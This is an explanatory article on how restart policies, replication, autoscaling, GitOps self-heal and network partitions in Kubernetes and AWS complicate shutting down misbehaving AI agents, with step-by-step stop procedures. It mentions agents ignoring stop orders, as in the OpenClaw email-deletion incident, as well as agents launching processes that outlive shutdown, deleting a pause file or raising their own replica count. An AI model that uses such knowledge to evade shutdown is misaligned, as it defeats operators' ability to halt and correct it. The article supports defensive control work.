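# How Auto-Restart, Replication and Orchestration Tooling Complicate Shutting Down Misbehaving AI Agents

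## What it takes to stop a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on other systems, for example by sending email, editing files, placing orders or starting other programs. Many companies run their agents on the same cloud software that runs their websites and databases. This software is designed to keep programs running, so it restarts programs that crash, replaces copies that disappear, saves progress and retries failed work.

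Auto-restart, replication and orchestration tooling can make a misbehaving agent harder to stop, because they can bring it back or finish what it began. They can also help, since software that places and counts every copy of a program can remove every copy too. A mechanism that lets an authorised person or a monitor halt an agent from outside is usually called a "kill switch". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, though the term suggests only one. A halt at any one of them leaves something else untouched.

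### The parts of a deployed agent

The model only produces text. It usually runs on the servers of the company that sells access to it, and the agent's operator reaches it over the internet.

The program that runs the loop, which engineers call the harness, sits elsewhere, on the operator's own machine or a rented one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness queries the model, identifies the actions called for in its reply, performs them, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request, not a decision. If the model writes "send this email", no email goes out until the harness sends it.

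Perez concludes from this that a model's written plan to resist its own shutdown has no effect until the harness executes it, and that people can stop the harness like other conventional software, by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection. This is correct, but less reassuring when the harness has broad permissions. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent permitted to run commands can start a second program, which may keep running after the agent is stopped.

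Tools are the functions through which the harness acts, such as a browser, a command line or a mail service. Most need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account. Saved state is the record of what the agent has done so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes how these pieces can be separated. Anthropic first put the harness, the record and the workspace where the agent runs code into one container (a sealed package of software). If the container failed, the session was lost. In the newer design, the record is a log outside the harness, and the credentials are kept in a vault that the agent's code cannot reach. When a harness crashes, a fresh one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

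The split design benefits customers because hours of work survive a crash. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that under the old arrangement, "when the container dies, the run dies with it", so an operator could reliably stop a run by killing its container. In the split design, a dead harness is routinely repaired, so an operator can't count on stopping the run by killing the harness.

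The remaining part is the software that keeps the harness itself alive, and it brings some vocabulary:

- A *process* is one running instance of a program on one machine.
- A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and walls it off from its neighbours on the machine.
- A *pod* is one or more containers that run together on the same machine. It is the unit that Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, starts and removes.
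- An *orchestrator*, of which Kubernetes is an example, starts, places, counts and replaces running programs across many machines.
- The *desired state* is the stored record of what should be running, which the orchestrator keeps trying to make true.

*Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, explains the last item by comparison with a thermostat. Someone sets the temperature they want, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room to that temperature. In Kubernetes, programs called controllers do the same for software. They repeatedly compare the record with what is running and correct any difference.

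No single party controls all these components. According to Perez, the model's provider can stop the model from answering, the company that deployed the agent can cut its access to tools, and that company or its cloud host can shut down the server that runs the harness. The provider has no access to the harness, and the cloud host cannot stop the model from answering other callers.

### Four meanings of "off"

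Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to email 3,000 customers about a refund. The agent writes the messages and takes twenty seconds to hand them to a mail service, which queues them and sends five a second. Every message states the wrong amount. Three minutes after the first email goes out, an operator kills the agent's process and confirms from the list of running programs that it has stopped. The mail service still has about 2,100 messages in its queue and keeps sending them.

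It is off, in one sense. The mail service has sent 900 emails and goes on sending the other 2,100.

People use "off" for at least four different conditions, and the example separates them:

| What "off" means | What can still happen | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| The process has exited | An orchestrator starts it again; other programs and queued work continue | True at minute three |
| The model no longer answers | The harness carries out instructions it already has | Easy to arrange, and no help: the queue never calls the model |
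| The agent can no longer act | Services finish work they accepted earlier | True once the shop revokes the agent's access to the mail service |
| No work the agent started can still act | Nothing new, though past effects remain | False until someone empties or pauses the queue |

An agent that has stopped in the sense of one row may not have stopped in the sense of another. A model can stop generating output while its harness is still running tool calls, and a process can exit and restart within seconds.

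Revoking a credential, the third row, may not stop messages the agent has already submitted, because the mail service may check the agent's password only once, when it accepts them. This is the row that misleads careful people, because revocation feels final. Zhu and Wang (2026) base their argument in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* on a similar case. An agent leaves a message in a durable queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token (a digital key) and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

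Their test suite reproduces the problem on a small scale. In three runs, the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew the agent's authority at its source, and an already scheduled action went through each time. The action failed in the runs that added a fence, which makes the receiving system refuse actions from a stopped agent. These few runs used their own simulated setup, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often real deployments fail this way.

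Engineers call the fourth condition quiescence, meaning that no remaining process, message or credential can produce a further effect under the stopped agent's authority. It is much harder to establish than the other three, because someone has to look for work the agent delegated to other agents, tasks it scheduled and programs it launched. Lu adds that a program might start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Killing the agent would then trigger the task the operator wanted to prevent, so the operator has to disable that task first.

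Lu proposes a separate verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions after the shutdown, without delaying it. Zhu and Wang also propose a checker, which can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". The last result matters because some outside services provide no way to check whether work is still pending, and a timeout from such a service is not evidence that the work has stopped.

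Even full quiescence repairs nothing. The 900 customers still have the wrong email.

### Halt time

How much damage an agent does before it stops depends on how long the stop takes. Halt time is the time from the start of the misbehaviour to the agent's last external effect, an external effect being any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a sent email or a payment. It has four components:

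*halt time = detection + decision + propagation + draining*

Detection lasts until a person notices the misbehavior or a monitor flags it. Decision lasts until someone with authority orders the stop. Propagation lasts until the order reaches the parts that must act on it, and draining lasts until actions already under way finish.

In the email case, using illustrative numbers, a complaint reaches the operator after 120 seconds. The operator takes 50 seconds to decide, and the kill command needs 10 seconds to take effect. By then, 2,100 emails are left in the queue, and sending them at five a second takes another 420 seconds. The halt time is 120 + 50 + 10 + 420 = 600 seconds, the same as if the operator had done nothing.

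If the operator pauses the mail queue instead, propagation takes longer, say 20 seconds, because the operator has to sign in to the mail service. Draining takes only about 2 seconds because few emails are already on their way out. Halt time drops to 192 seconds and the damage to 960 emails. The value of better monitoring also depends on which component the operator stops. Detecting the problem a minute sooner would prevent another 300 emails with the queue pause, but none with the process kill, unless the kill landed within the first 20 seconds, before the agent had handed over all its emails.

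Any of the four terms can be the problem. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email. The screenshot that Willison (2026) reposted shows her asking at 6:00 PM what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it carried on. Detection and decision took about a minute. Propagation failed because her messages reached the agent's chat but didn't stop it. She had to run to the host computer, where, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she terminated it.

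In aviation, the decision to stop is the weak point. Pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, and they always have the means to do so, but Perez cites a finding that they abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Operators may not know that draining, by default, gives an agent time to keep running. When someone deletes a pod, Kubernetes signals its processes to finish up and allows them 30 seconds by default before killing them, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. This lets a web server complete open requests, but it also lets a misbehaving agent continue misbehaving. An operator can force the deletion, but Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that anything has stopped. The documentation warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", so the pod can disappear from the operator's screen while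 the agent is still running.

### A healthy process and acceptable behaviour

The orchestrator checks every few seconds whether its programs are running, but a misbehaving agent can still pass these checks. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes the tests. One kind of probe requests a web page from the program and passes if the program returns any status code from 200 to 399, whatever the page contains. Another passes if a network port is open. If the operator configures no probe, Kubernetes counts the result as a success.

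The refund agent passes all of these while it sends 3,000 wrong emails. Körbächer (2026) points out in *The Four Pillars of Agentic AI Infrastructure on Kubernetes* that an agent can return a success code after failing completely at its task. He also describes the opposite error, where a traditional orchestrator can mistake normal behavior for a failure because the agent set up a temporary environment, ran a script in it and tore it down on purpose.

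Kubernetes lets a probe run any command inside the container, so an operator could in principle write one that consults a monitor that evaluates the agent's behaviour. But failing a probe may not stop the agent. When a liveness probe fails three times in a row (the default), Kubernetes kills the container and then applies the restart policy, the setting that determines whether a program starts again after it exits. Under two of the three available policies, the agent restarts. When a readiness probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending traffic to the pod but leaves the program running, so an agent that needs no incoming traffic can keep working. Both responses make sense for a web server that has frozen or is overloaded, but not for an agent that is working properly and doing harm.

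An orchestrator can also undo a deliberate kill. Kubernetes's default restart policy, "Always", restarts a process after any termination, including a clean exit that reports success. It treats a process that an operator killed the same way as one that crashed. Even a perfectly corrigible agent, meaning one that tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by authorised people, will exit cleanly when told to quit and then be restarted under the default policy.

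Whether a stopped agent stays stopped depends on whether someone has recorded the intention to stop it where the software checks. For example, Docker is a common tool for running containers on a single machine. According to Docker's *Start containers automatically*, when a person stops a container by hand, Docker ignores the restart policy until its own background program restarts or somebody starts the container again. The person who stopped the container may not have in mind that the record of the stop expires.

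In Kubernetes, an operator records the decision to stop an agent by changing the desired state, which specifies what should be running. If the operator kills a process while the desired state still calls for it, Kubernetes starts a replacement. Lowering the number of copies in the desired state works even for large deployments, because the controllers that would have replaced missing copies then remove the surplus ones. The refund emails are in a separate mail service that doesn't use Kubernetes' records, so the operator has to stop them there as well.

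## Restart policies and controllers that bring a killed agent back

Kubernetes stores the desired state in a hierarchy of records, and a controller at each level corrects the level below. If an operator stops an agent at one level, the controller above may start it again.

The shop's refund agent is now deployed as three replicas (identical running copies). To set this up, the operator submitted a Deployment, a record that asks for three copies and describes what each should contain. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* (2026) describes what happens next. One controller finds that the Deployment has no ReplicaSet, a second record that holds the count at three, and creates one. Another controller finds that the ReplicaSet has no pods and creates three. A scheduler assigns each pod to a machine, where a program called the kubelet starts the containers. Each component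 works out only the next step in the sequence.

### Killing the process

Suppose the operator logs in to one of the machines and kills the agent's process. What the kubelet does next depends on the pod's restart policy, for which Kubernetes allows three values:

| Restart policy | The agent exits cleanly | The operator kills it by force |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Restarts | Restarts |
| OnFailure | Stays down | Restarts |
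| Never | Stays down | Stays down |

Under OnFailure, an agent that shuts itself down when asked exits with code 0, which means success, and stays down. If the agent ignores the request and the operator has to kill it, the exit code is 137, which counts as a failure, so the policy restarts it. Linux gives the same code when the system kills a program for using too much memory, so the code alone doesn't show that a person wanted the program stopped.

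The shop can't choose OnFailure or Never anyway, because a Deployment permits only Always. The other two are available for Jobs, which run work that should finish, but a Job's controller creates pods to get that work done. The documentation warns that even under Never, containers may run again unexpectedly after the kubelet restarts or loses its connection to the rest of the system. Since version 1.36, a helper container can also restart its entire pod by exiting with a chosen code, even under Never.

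### How little the restart delay restrains an agent

The kubelet restarts a container immediately after its first exit. After later exits it waits 10 seconds, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then 300 seconds each time. A container that crashes as soon as it starts will therefore restart 16 times in the first hour. The restarts continue indefinitely, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to shorten the delays.

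These values come from the documentation for version 1.36. Kubernetes (2026) released version 1.37 in August, and none of the changes highlighted in the announcement affects these values.

According to KEP-4603, early Kubernetes contributors intended the restart delay only to slow down failing containers, which can overload the kubelet if they restart too fast. An agent that runs smoothly while doing harm creates no such load. Once a container has run for ten minutes without a problem, the kubelet resets the delay and treats the next exit as the first. If an operator kills the refund agent after every eleven minutes of running, it restarts immediately each time. If the operator kills it after every nine minutes, the delay climbs to its five-minute maximum, but the agent still runs for nine minutes out of every fourteen.

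Short runs can also do a lot of damage. The refund agent can hand 3,000 emails to the mail service in 20 seconds. If it then exits cleanly without recording its progress, each restart begins again at the top of the customer list. Under the Always policy, the kubelet restarts that one copy 15 times in the first hour, and the agent submits another 45,000 emails.

Some Kubernetes users are asking for faster restarts. KEP-4603 cites a request with more than 250 positive reactions, and lists AI workloads among those disrupted when one failed pod holds up all the others. The proposal would start the restart delay at 1 second and cap it at 60 seconds, so a container that crashes instantly would restart about 65 times in the first hour. This option was still experimental and off by default in version 1.36. Administrators can already lower the maximum delay on any machine to as little as 1 second.

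### Deleting pods and ReplicaSets

Next, the operator deletes one of the pods. The ReplicaSet controller counts two pods instead of the three specified in its record, and creates another. In LearnKube's demonstration, deleting one of three web-server pods leaves three on the list, one with a new name. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* confirms that the controller replaces pods deleted "for any reason".

The new pod also starts with no restart delay, since the delay applies only to containers that restart inside the same pod. KEP-4603 mentions tools that delete pods with accumulated delays to force a faster restart. An operator who deletes a crashing agent's pod, hoping to stop the agent, likewise makes it restart faster.

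Deleting pods can briefly increase the number of running agents. The ReplicaSet controller stops counting a pod once the pod begins to shut down, so the replacement can start while the old copy is still shutting down. An operator who deletes all three pods at once may have six agents running for up to 30 seconds.

Investigators who want to preserve a misbehaving agent for study can detach its pod by changing its labels, the tags that a ReplicaSet uses to recognise its pods. The agent keeps running, but the ReplicaSet controller starts a fresh copy beside it.

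If the operator then deletes the ReplicaSet, its pods are deleted too, but the Deployment controller finds that the Deployment has no ReplicaSet and creates a new one, and three new pods follow. The Kubernetes guide to Deployments tells users not to manage these ReplicaSets themselves. This behavior has confused users since at least 2016, when one filed a bug report at Red Hat, whose OpenShift product is built on Kubernetes. The user complained that deleting an older equivalent of a ReplicaSet had not removed it. A developer replied that the deletion had worked, but the higher-level controller had recreated the object. He added that the team had discussed a command-line warning and decided against it.

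These controllers can't distinguish a deliberate deletion from an accident. As LearnKube explains, they react to the current state rather than to events, so they have no information about why an operator deleted a pod.

Setting the Deployment's replica count to zero stops the agent unless something that manages the Deployment overrides the change. Deleting the Deployment normally removes its ReplicaSet and pods too, but the "orphan" option leaves them running, and Red Hat's *Dependent objects are not deleted when deployment is removed* documents a case in OpenShift where they survived an ordinary deletion. An operator should therefore list the pods afterwards to check that they are gone.

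### When the configuration lives in a repository

Many teams keep their Deployments as text files in a Git repository, which records each change and its author. Argo CD compares those files with the cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, and can automatically update the cluster to match them. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, changes made directly in the cluster don't trigger a correction by default. If the team turns on the self-heal setting, Argo CD restores the repository's version, after five seconds by default.

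Panaversity's course on the subject uses an AI agent as its example. The repository specifies three replicas, and someone changes the running Deployment to ten. The course presents self-heal as a way to revert such "unauthorized changes". KodeKloud describes the same reversal when someone scales up a Deployment by hand, unless the team has configured Argo CD to ignore the replica count. An emergency change from three replicas to zero is the same kind of mismatch, so Argo CD would revert that too.

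Even with self-heal off, the stop may be temporary. Automated sync responds to new commits, so if a colleague commits a fix to an unrelated setting, the sync can bring back all three agents.

By default, deleting an agent's file from the repository doesn't stop the agent. Argo CD keeps resources running after their files disappear, to protect against accidental deletion. A team can turn on automatic deletion, but even then Argo CD won't delete an application's last remaining resources without a further setting. The reliable way to stop the agent is to keep the file and set its replica count to zero.

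Argo CD checks the repository only at intervals, so it can take up to three minutes to pick up a committed replica count of zero. An operator who needs to act faster can turn off automated sync for the application, scale the Deployment to zero directly, and then commit the new count. This fails if the application is managed by an ApplicationSet, a template that generates the settings for many applications. Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* explains that the controller will overwrite a change to the sync setting unless the template is configured to ignore that field.

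At every level of this chain, a stop lasts only if no higher record still specifies that the agent should run. Operators should therefore write the stop into the highest record of desired state, so that the controllers apply it at the levels below. They need to know in advance which record that is and have permission to change it. Someone on call at night may have full control of the cluster but need a colleague's approval to change the repository.

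### Signals and grace periods

Even setting the replica count to zero in the right place doesn't stop the agents at once, because Kubernetes gives each pod a grace period to finish up. The default is 30 seconds, and the refund agent needs only 20 to send its entire mailing. The period begins with the signal TERM, a request to exit that the program can ignore, and ends with KILL, which no program can intercept.

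TERM goes only to the first process in each container, so a background program that the agent started may never receive it. KILL goes to every process still running in the container.

A team can set a much longer grace period to protect hours of work, and if the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full period begins again. For a single deletion, an operator can shorten the period to one second, which leaves the agent almost no time. Kubernetes still waits for confirmation that the agent has stopped, which it doesn't do in a forced deletion. When an operator scales a Deployment to zero replicas, Kubernetes uses the grace period in the pod's own settings, so the team has to choose a short one beforehand if it wants the agent to stop quickly. Kubernetes skips the grace period altogether when it kills all of a pod's containers to restart them.

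### Supervisors and watchdog scripts on a single machine

Agents that run outside Kubernetes often have a supervisor too. On Linux this is usually systemd, which can restart a service after any exit. It doesn't restart a service that an operator stops with systemd's own stop command, but a service set to start at boot will return at the next reboot unless the operator also disables it. By default, systemd stops restarting a service that has started five times within ten seconds. In Docker, a container that an operator stops manually will start again when Docker itself restarts if its restart policy is "always", but not if it is "unless-stopped".

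The equivalent on a Mac is launchd. Whoff's *Building a crash-tolerant AI agent with launchd watchdog* describes a setup for 13 agents in which launchd restarts the main agent after any exit, at most once every ten seconds. The agent was back in under 15 seconds after each of three simulated crashes. A second script checks the agent's memory every two minutes and, if it uses more than 3,500 MB, restarts it by sending TERM, on the assumption that launchd will start it again.

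In this setup, the startup script opens the agent in a detached terminal session and then ends, so launchd supervises the script and not the agent. Unloading the launchd job would prevent further restarts but would probably leave the current agent running. The operator would have to unload the job and then kill the agent.

Some companies write their own supervisor. GenBrain AI's *The Outer Loop*, a post the company attributes to its marketing agent, describes a 600-line script that restarts a coding agent inside a Kubernetes pod. After a crash, the script resumes the same conversation. After three crashes in a row, it archives the conversation and starts a new one, and if that fails, it wipes all saved state. An operator who kept killing the agent would therefore cause the script to start it afresh. If the operator also killed the script, the container would exit and Kubernetes would restart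 it, along with the script and the agent.

The company runs seven agents this way, and each restarts about 50 times a day, so an operator's kill would be one event among roughly 350. Even without a kill, the script restarted one agent every two seconds because it counted old messages in the agent's inbox as pending work, and the needless restarts ran up charges. The company raised the default wait to 60 seconds and changed the script so that each message can wake an agent only once.

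GenBrain AI's script has a stop control: it starts no new session if a file named PAUSE exists in the workspace folder. This follows the rule about desired state, since the stop is recorded in a place the script checks before it acts. But the post describes checks only between sessions or before the script types into one, so a session already under way would apparently continue. An agent that can edit its own workspace might also be able to delete the file.

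### Stopping every copy with one command

Without an orchestrator, the operator may have no replica count to set to zero. LearnKube describes the older practice of logging in to one machine after another and starting each process by script. Stopping an agent meant logging in to each machine again, so the operator had to know every machine that was running a copy. With a Deployment, one command removes all the managed copies, however many there are.

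That command also lasts longer than a kill signal, which acts once, on the processes that exist at that moment. Controllers keep the count at zero for as long as zero remains in the record. If a controller crashes halfway through removing the agents, it reads the record when it restarts and finishes removing them. Controllers can also remove copies that the Deployment didn't create. Kubernetes' ReplicaSet page gives an example in which someone manually starts two extra pods with labels that match an existing ReplicaSet. The controller adopts them and immediately terminates them because they exceed the count in the record. With the count at zero, it would do the same to any unowned pod with the agent's labels.

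Self-heal can also help contain an agent. If an agent had credentials for the cluster and raised its own count from three to ten, Argo CD would put it back to three. Once the repository sets the count to zero, Argo CD restores the zero if the agent, or a colleague who doesn't know about the incident, raises the count in the cluster. Autoscalers, which adjust the count to demand, won't necessarily undo the zero either, since the one built into Kubernetes distinguishes a zero that a person set from one that it set itself.

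Operators can also enforce a stop without finding the highest record. All the controllers create pods through a single component, the API server, which can apply policies that reject particular requests. A policy that rejected the refund agent's pods would block replacements whatever the repository specified. Kubernetes 1.37 lets administrators load such policies from files on disk, where nobody can remove them through Kubernetes' own interface. The policy wouldn't affect existing pods, and the kubelet would keep restarting their containers, so the operator would still have to delete those pods.

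These tools make a hasty shutdown less reliable and a prepared one much more reliable. An operator who simply kills the process is worse off with Kubernetes, which starts a replacement, than with a bare process, which nothing restarts. A team that has identified the top-level record that sets the number of copies, and has rehearsed changing it, can remove every managed copy by setting that number to zero. This takes about as long as the grace period, plus the time the change needs to propagate. It removes only the copies that the Deployment manages. An agent with permission to create Deployments could start a second one with a different name and labels, and setting the first to zero would not affect it.

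## Replicas, autoscaling and failover

Setting the replica count to zero removes every managed copy of an agent, provided nothing else changes that number. Autoscalers are designed to change it, and cloud platforms run similar software to adjust the number of machines. Failover software moves work to a standby copy, machine or region when the original appears to have failed.

### How an autoscaler sets the number of copies

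The autoscaler built into Kubernetes runs every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. It compares a measurement, such as processor use, with a target and calculates a new count:

*new count = current count × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up*

If three refund agents average 90% processor use against a target of 60%, the autoscaler multiplies 3 by 90/60 to get 4.5, then rounds up and requests five agents. It makes no change when average use is within 10% of the target.

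By default, the autoscaler adds copies much faster than it removes them. Every 15 seconds it can add up to four copies or double the count, whichever is more. When reducing the count, it uses the highest count it calculated over the previous five minutes. Three agents with a very long queue could become 7, then 14, 28, 56 and 100 within about a minute of the first increase, if the cluster has room and the new copies start promptly. An agent that adds tasks to the queue it reads from could cause this growth without permission to create copies.

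If an operator cuts the replica count from ten to one to keep some service going during an investigation, the autoscaler can raise it again at the next check. Setting the Deployment to zero is safer because, if the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, it stops adjusting the count until somebody changes the count or the minimum.

Version 1.37 complicated this by letting the autoscaler take an idle program down to zero copies and start it again when work arrives. According to Kubernetes, the autoscaler marks its own zeros with a status called ScaledToZero and treats a zero without the mark as a manual pause. A stop therefore holds if copies were running when the operator set the count to zero. But if the refund agent was idle and the autoscaler had already removed every copy, setting the count to zero again changes nothing, so the mark presumably stays and the next refund request starts the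 agent. Deleting the autoscaler while the count is at zero avoids this.

Other software can also overwrite a replica count that an administrator has set to zero. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* concerns a program that manages GitLab installations. The program restored the replica counts of components that administrators had scaled to zero for a backup, until developers changed it to leave counts of zero alone.

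Autoscaling also affects the advice to put the stop in the highest record. Kubernetes recommends omitting the replica count from a Deployment's configuration file when an autoscaler manages it, because otherwise every update of the file resets the count. A team that follows this recommendation has to add a line to its Git repository setting the count to zero, rather than change an existing one. But as long as the file has no count, Argo CD has none to restore, so a zero set directly in the cluster should last.

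### KEDA and groups of cloud machines

KEDA is an open-source add-on that scales Kubernetes programs based on how much work is waiting. According to KEDA's *Scaling Deployments, StatefulSets & Custom Resources*, it starts the first copy when a message arrives, and Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler adds any further copies. By default, one waiting message is enough to start the first copy. An operator who sets the Deployment to zero while work is still in the queue should therefore expect KEDA to start the agent again.

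The supported way to stop a program that KEDA scales is to add the setting `paused-replicas`, set to "0", to KEDA's own record. KEDA then removes all copies and pauses. A similar setting, `paused`, stops the scaling but keeps the current copies, so an operator who uses it alone leaves the misbehaving agents running. JorTurFer (2022), in *Pause autoscaling doesn't work from 0->1 or 1->0*, reported that KEDA took a program to zero as `paused-replicas` instructed, then restarted it because messages were waiting. The developers fixed the bug, but a team should still rehearse the pause with messages in the queue.

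Cutting KEDA off from the queue may not stop the agents, because a team can configure KEDA to run a fixed number of copies when it can't read the queue. Lowering the number of copies doesn't let the operator choose which one to remove. If one of four copies is misbehaving and the operator asks for three, Kubernetes may remove a healthy one.

Cloud platforms do the same for rented virtual machines. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, an Auto Scaling group maintains a chosen number of them. AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group* explains that the group treats any machine that is no longer running as an immediate failure and replaces it. This includes machines that a person shut down. Switching off an agent's server therefore produces a new server, and a new agent too if the agent starts at boot. AWS can also check whether a program answers web requests, in which case killing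 the agent's process could lead the group to replace the whole machine.

AWS's *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes* lists the functions of an Auto Scaling group that an operator can suspend. The most useful one here is Launch, which adds machines. According to AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes*, a group with Launch suspended still removes unhealthy machines but doesn't replace them. Before resuming Launch, the operator should set the group's desired number of machines to zero, or the group will immediately replace them all. The operator shouldn't suspend every function, because the group needs Terminate to remove machines. AWS's *Considerations for suspending processes* notes that force-deleting the group terminates its machines even if Terminate is suspended.

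| Software | What can bring the agent back | Supported way to keep it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler | New work, if the autoscaler set the zero itself | Set the count to zero while copies are running, or delete the autoscaler once the count is zero |
| KEDA | Any waiting message, by default | Set `paused-replicas` to "0" |
| AWS Auto Scaling group | Any machine that stops running | Suspend Launch, terminate the machines, then set the desired number to zero before resuming |

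### The chance of stopping every copy

Suppose a stop command works on each copy with probability 0.99, independently of the others. With 100 copies, the probability that all of them stop is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and on average one copy survives. A 99% chance of stopping all 100 requires a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per copy. Sending the command twice would achieve this if the attempts were independent, since each copy would survive both with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

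One agent left running can do as much harm as the whole group. A single refund agent can submit emails to the mail service 30 times faster than the service sends them, so stopping 99 of 100 agents wouldn't slow the wrong emails at all. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million because one of its eight servers was outdated.

But failures are often not independent. All the copies run the same harness, so a bug that makes one ignore a request to exit probably affects the other 99. An operator whose credentials have expired can't stop any of them. If every failure had a single shared cause, all 100 copies would stop 99% of the time, and none would stop the other 1%. A complete stop would be much more likely than the 0.37 chance with independent failures, but each failure would be far worse, and sending the command again wouldn't help. Controllers already retry many of the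 independent failures, so the remaining failures mostly have shared causes, such as a broken network connection.

### Step by step through a network partition

A partition is a network fault that prevents machines on one side from reaching those on the other. In Kubernetes, the most important partition separates a machine from the control plane, the central components that hold the cluster's records and run its controllers. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* describes what happens then on EKS, AWS's hosted version of Kubernetes.

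Suppose one of the three refund agents is on a machine that loses contact with the control plane but can still reach the mail service. With default settings, events run as follows:

1. **At 0 seconds**, the machine's kubelet can no longer report to the control plane, which it normally does every 10 seconds. The agent keeps sending emails.
2. **At 40 seconds**, the control plane marks the machine as unreachable. Kubernetes' *Node Status* gives 50 seconds as the default outside EKS.
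3. **At 340 seconds**, after five more minutes, the control plane marks the old pod for deletion. The ReplicaSet controller starts a replacement on another machine, so four agents are running.
4. **At 400 seconds**, an operator sets the replica count to zero. The three reachable agents stop within their grace period. The fourth continues, because its kubelet can't receive the order.
5. **When the connection returns**, the kubelet learns that it should delete the pod. The agent gets its own grace period and then stops.

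No default setting limits how long the agent can run before the connection returns. Until then, the pod's status is "Terminating", the same status an operator sees during a normal shutdown. Kubernetes may also record the pod's phase as "Failed", which it defines as all containers having terminated, even though the agent is still running.

The timings in this example come from configuration settings. AWS tested its scenarios and reports which pods kept running, but it gives no measured halt times with or without failover.

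Whether Kubernetes starts a replacement also depends on how many machines become unreachable. If fewer than 55% of the machines in a zone (a group of machines in the same location) are unreachable, EKS replaces their pods. At 55% or more, it generally cancels the replacements in clusters of more than three machines. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, other Kubernetes clusters cancel them only if they have 50 machines or fewer, while larger clusters slow to replacing the pods of one machine every 100 seconds. If every machine in the cluster becomes unreachable at once, the control plane treats this as a fault in its own connection and replaces nothing. This prevents duplicate agents, but all the originals keep running and nobody can stop them through Kubernetes.

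### Deployments and StatefulSets

A Deployment treats its pods as interchangeable, so its controllers will start a new one without confirming that the old one has stopped. Kubernetes offers a stricter alternative, the StatefulSet, which gives each pod a fixed identity and allows at most one running pod per identity. Teams use it for databases and other programs that could corrupt data if two copies ran under the same identity.

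If the refund agents run in a StatefulSet, the partition doesn't lead to a fourth one. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that the controller can't create a replacement until the old pod's name is free. The name becomes free when the kubelet reconnects and confirms the deletion, when someone or the control plane deletes the machine's record, or when an operator force-deletes the pod.

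The unreachable agent keeps running under either arrangement. A StatefulSet doesn't start a replacement, so the service is one copy short until somebody intervenes. Operators may then be tempted to force the deletion of the old pod. Kubernetes treats a forced deletion as the operator's assertion that the old pod will never contact the others again. If that assertion is wrong, two agents share one identity.

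### Powering off the machine

The crudest remedy is to cut power to the unreachable machine. An operator can then mark it "out-of-service", and Kubernetes force-deletes its pods and starts replacements elsewhere. Kubernetes (2023) requires the operator to first verify that the machine is off and not restarting. Red Hat's *Detach volumes after non-graceful node shutdown* warns that marking a machine that is still running can corrupt its file system.

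Kubernetes' *KEP-2268*, the design document for this procedure, leaves the checking to people and gives a more automatic approach as a future goal. The operator needs a way to reach the machine without the broken connection, such as the cloud provider's controls. If the machine belongs to an Auto Scaling group, AWS will replace it, but that does no harm as long as the Deployment's replica count is zero.

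Even rebooting the node can stop the agent until the partition ends. A restarted kubelet has to get its list of pods from the control plane, and AWS found that it can't start ordinary pods without that list. Killing only the agent's process is less reliable, because a kubelet that has kept running still has its earlier list and may restart the agent.

### Leases and the limit they put on halt time

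A lease is permission that expires unless the holder renews it, so unlike power-off, it doesn't require anyone to act after contact is lost. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation might hold a ten-second lease on a file, during which the server won't let anyone change that file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change without needing a reply.

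An agent's harness can work the same way, checking for a valid lease before each action. An operator stops the agent by refusing to renew the lease, and a network partition also stops it, because renewals can't get through. Kubernetes also uses leases, but only to track whether machines are available. When a kubelet's lease lapses, the control plane starts the countdown to a replacement, but the programs on the machine keep running.

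Let *L* be the lease length, *E* the largest clock error over that period, and *A* the longest time an action can keep having effects after it starts if nobody can interrupt it. Suppose the harness loses contact at time 0, just after renewing the lease.

- By an accurate clock, the lease expires no later than *L*.
- If the harness's clock is slow, the harness may treat the lease as valid until *L + E*.
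- It may start one last action just before then, which can have effects until *L + E + A*.

So, counting from the loss of contact:

*halt time ≤ L + E + A*

The harness must date each lease from when it sent the renewal request; otherwise, the reply's travel time extends the lease. Gray and Cheriton handle the same problem by subtracting the travel time and an allowance for clock error from the holder's lease.

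If the lease lasts 30 seconds, the clock error is one second and each email is sent individually in at most a second, the refund agent halts within 30 + 1 + 1 = 32 seconds. At five emails a second, it sends at most 160. The replacement in the partition example starts at 340 seconds, so the two copies never overlap. But if the agent hands all 3,000 emails to the mail service in one batch, the service needs 600 seconds to send them. The limit then rises to 631 seconds, and the lease may not prevent any of the wrong emails. Breaking up the batch would help more than shortening the lease to ten seconds, which would save only 20 seconds.

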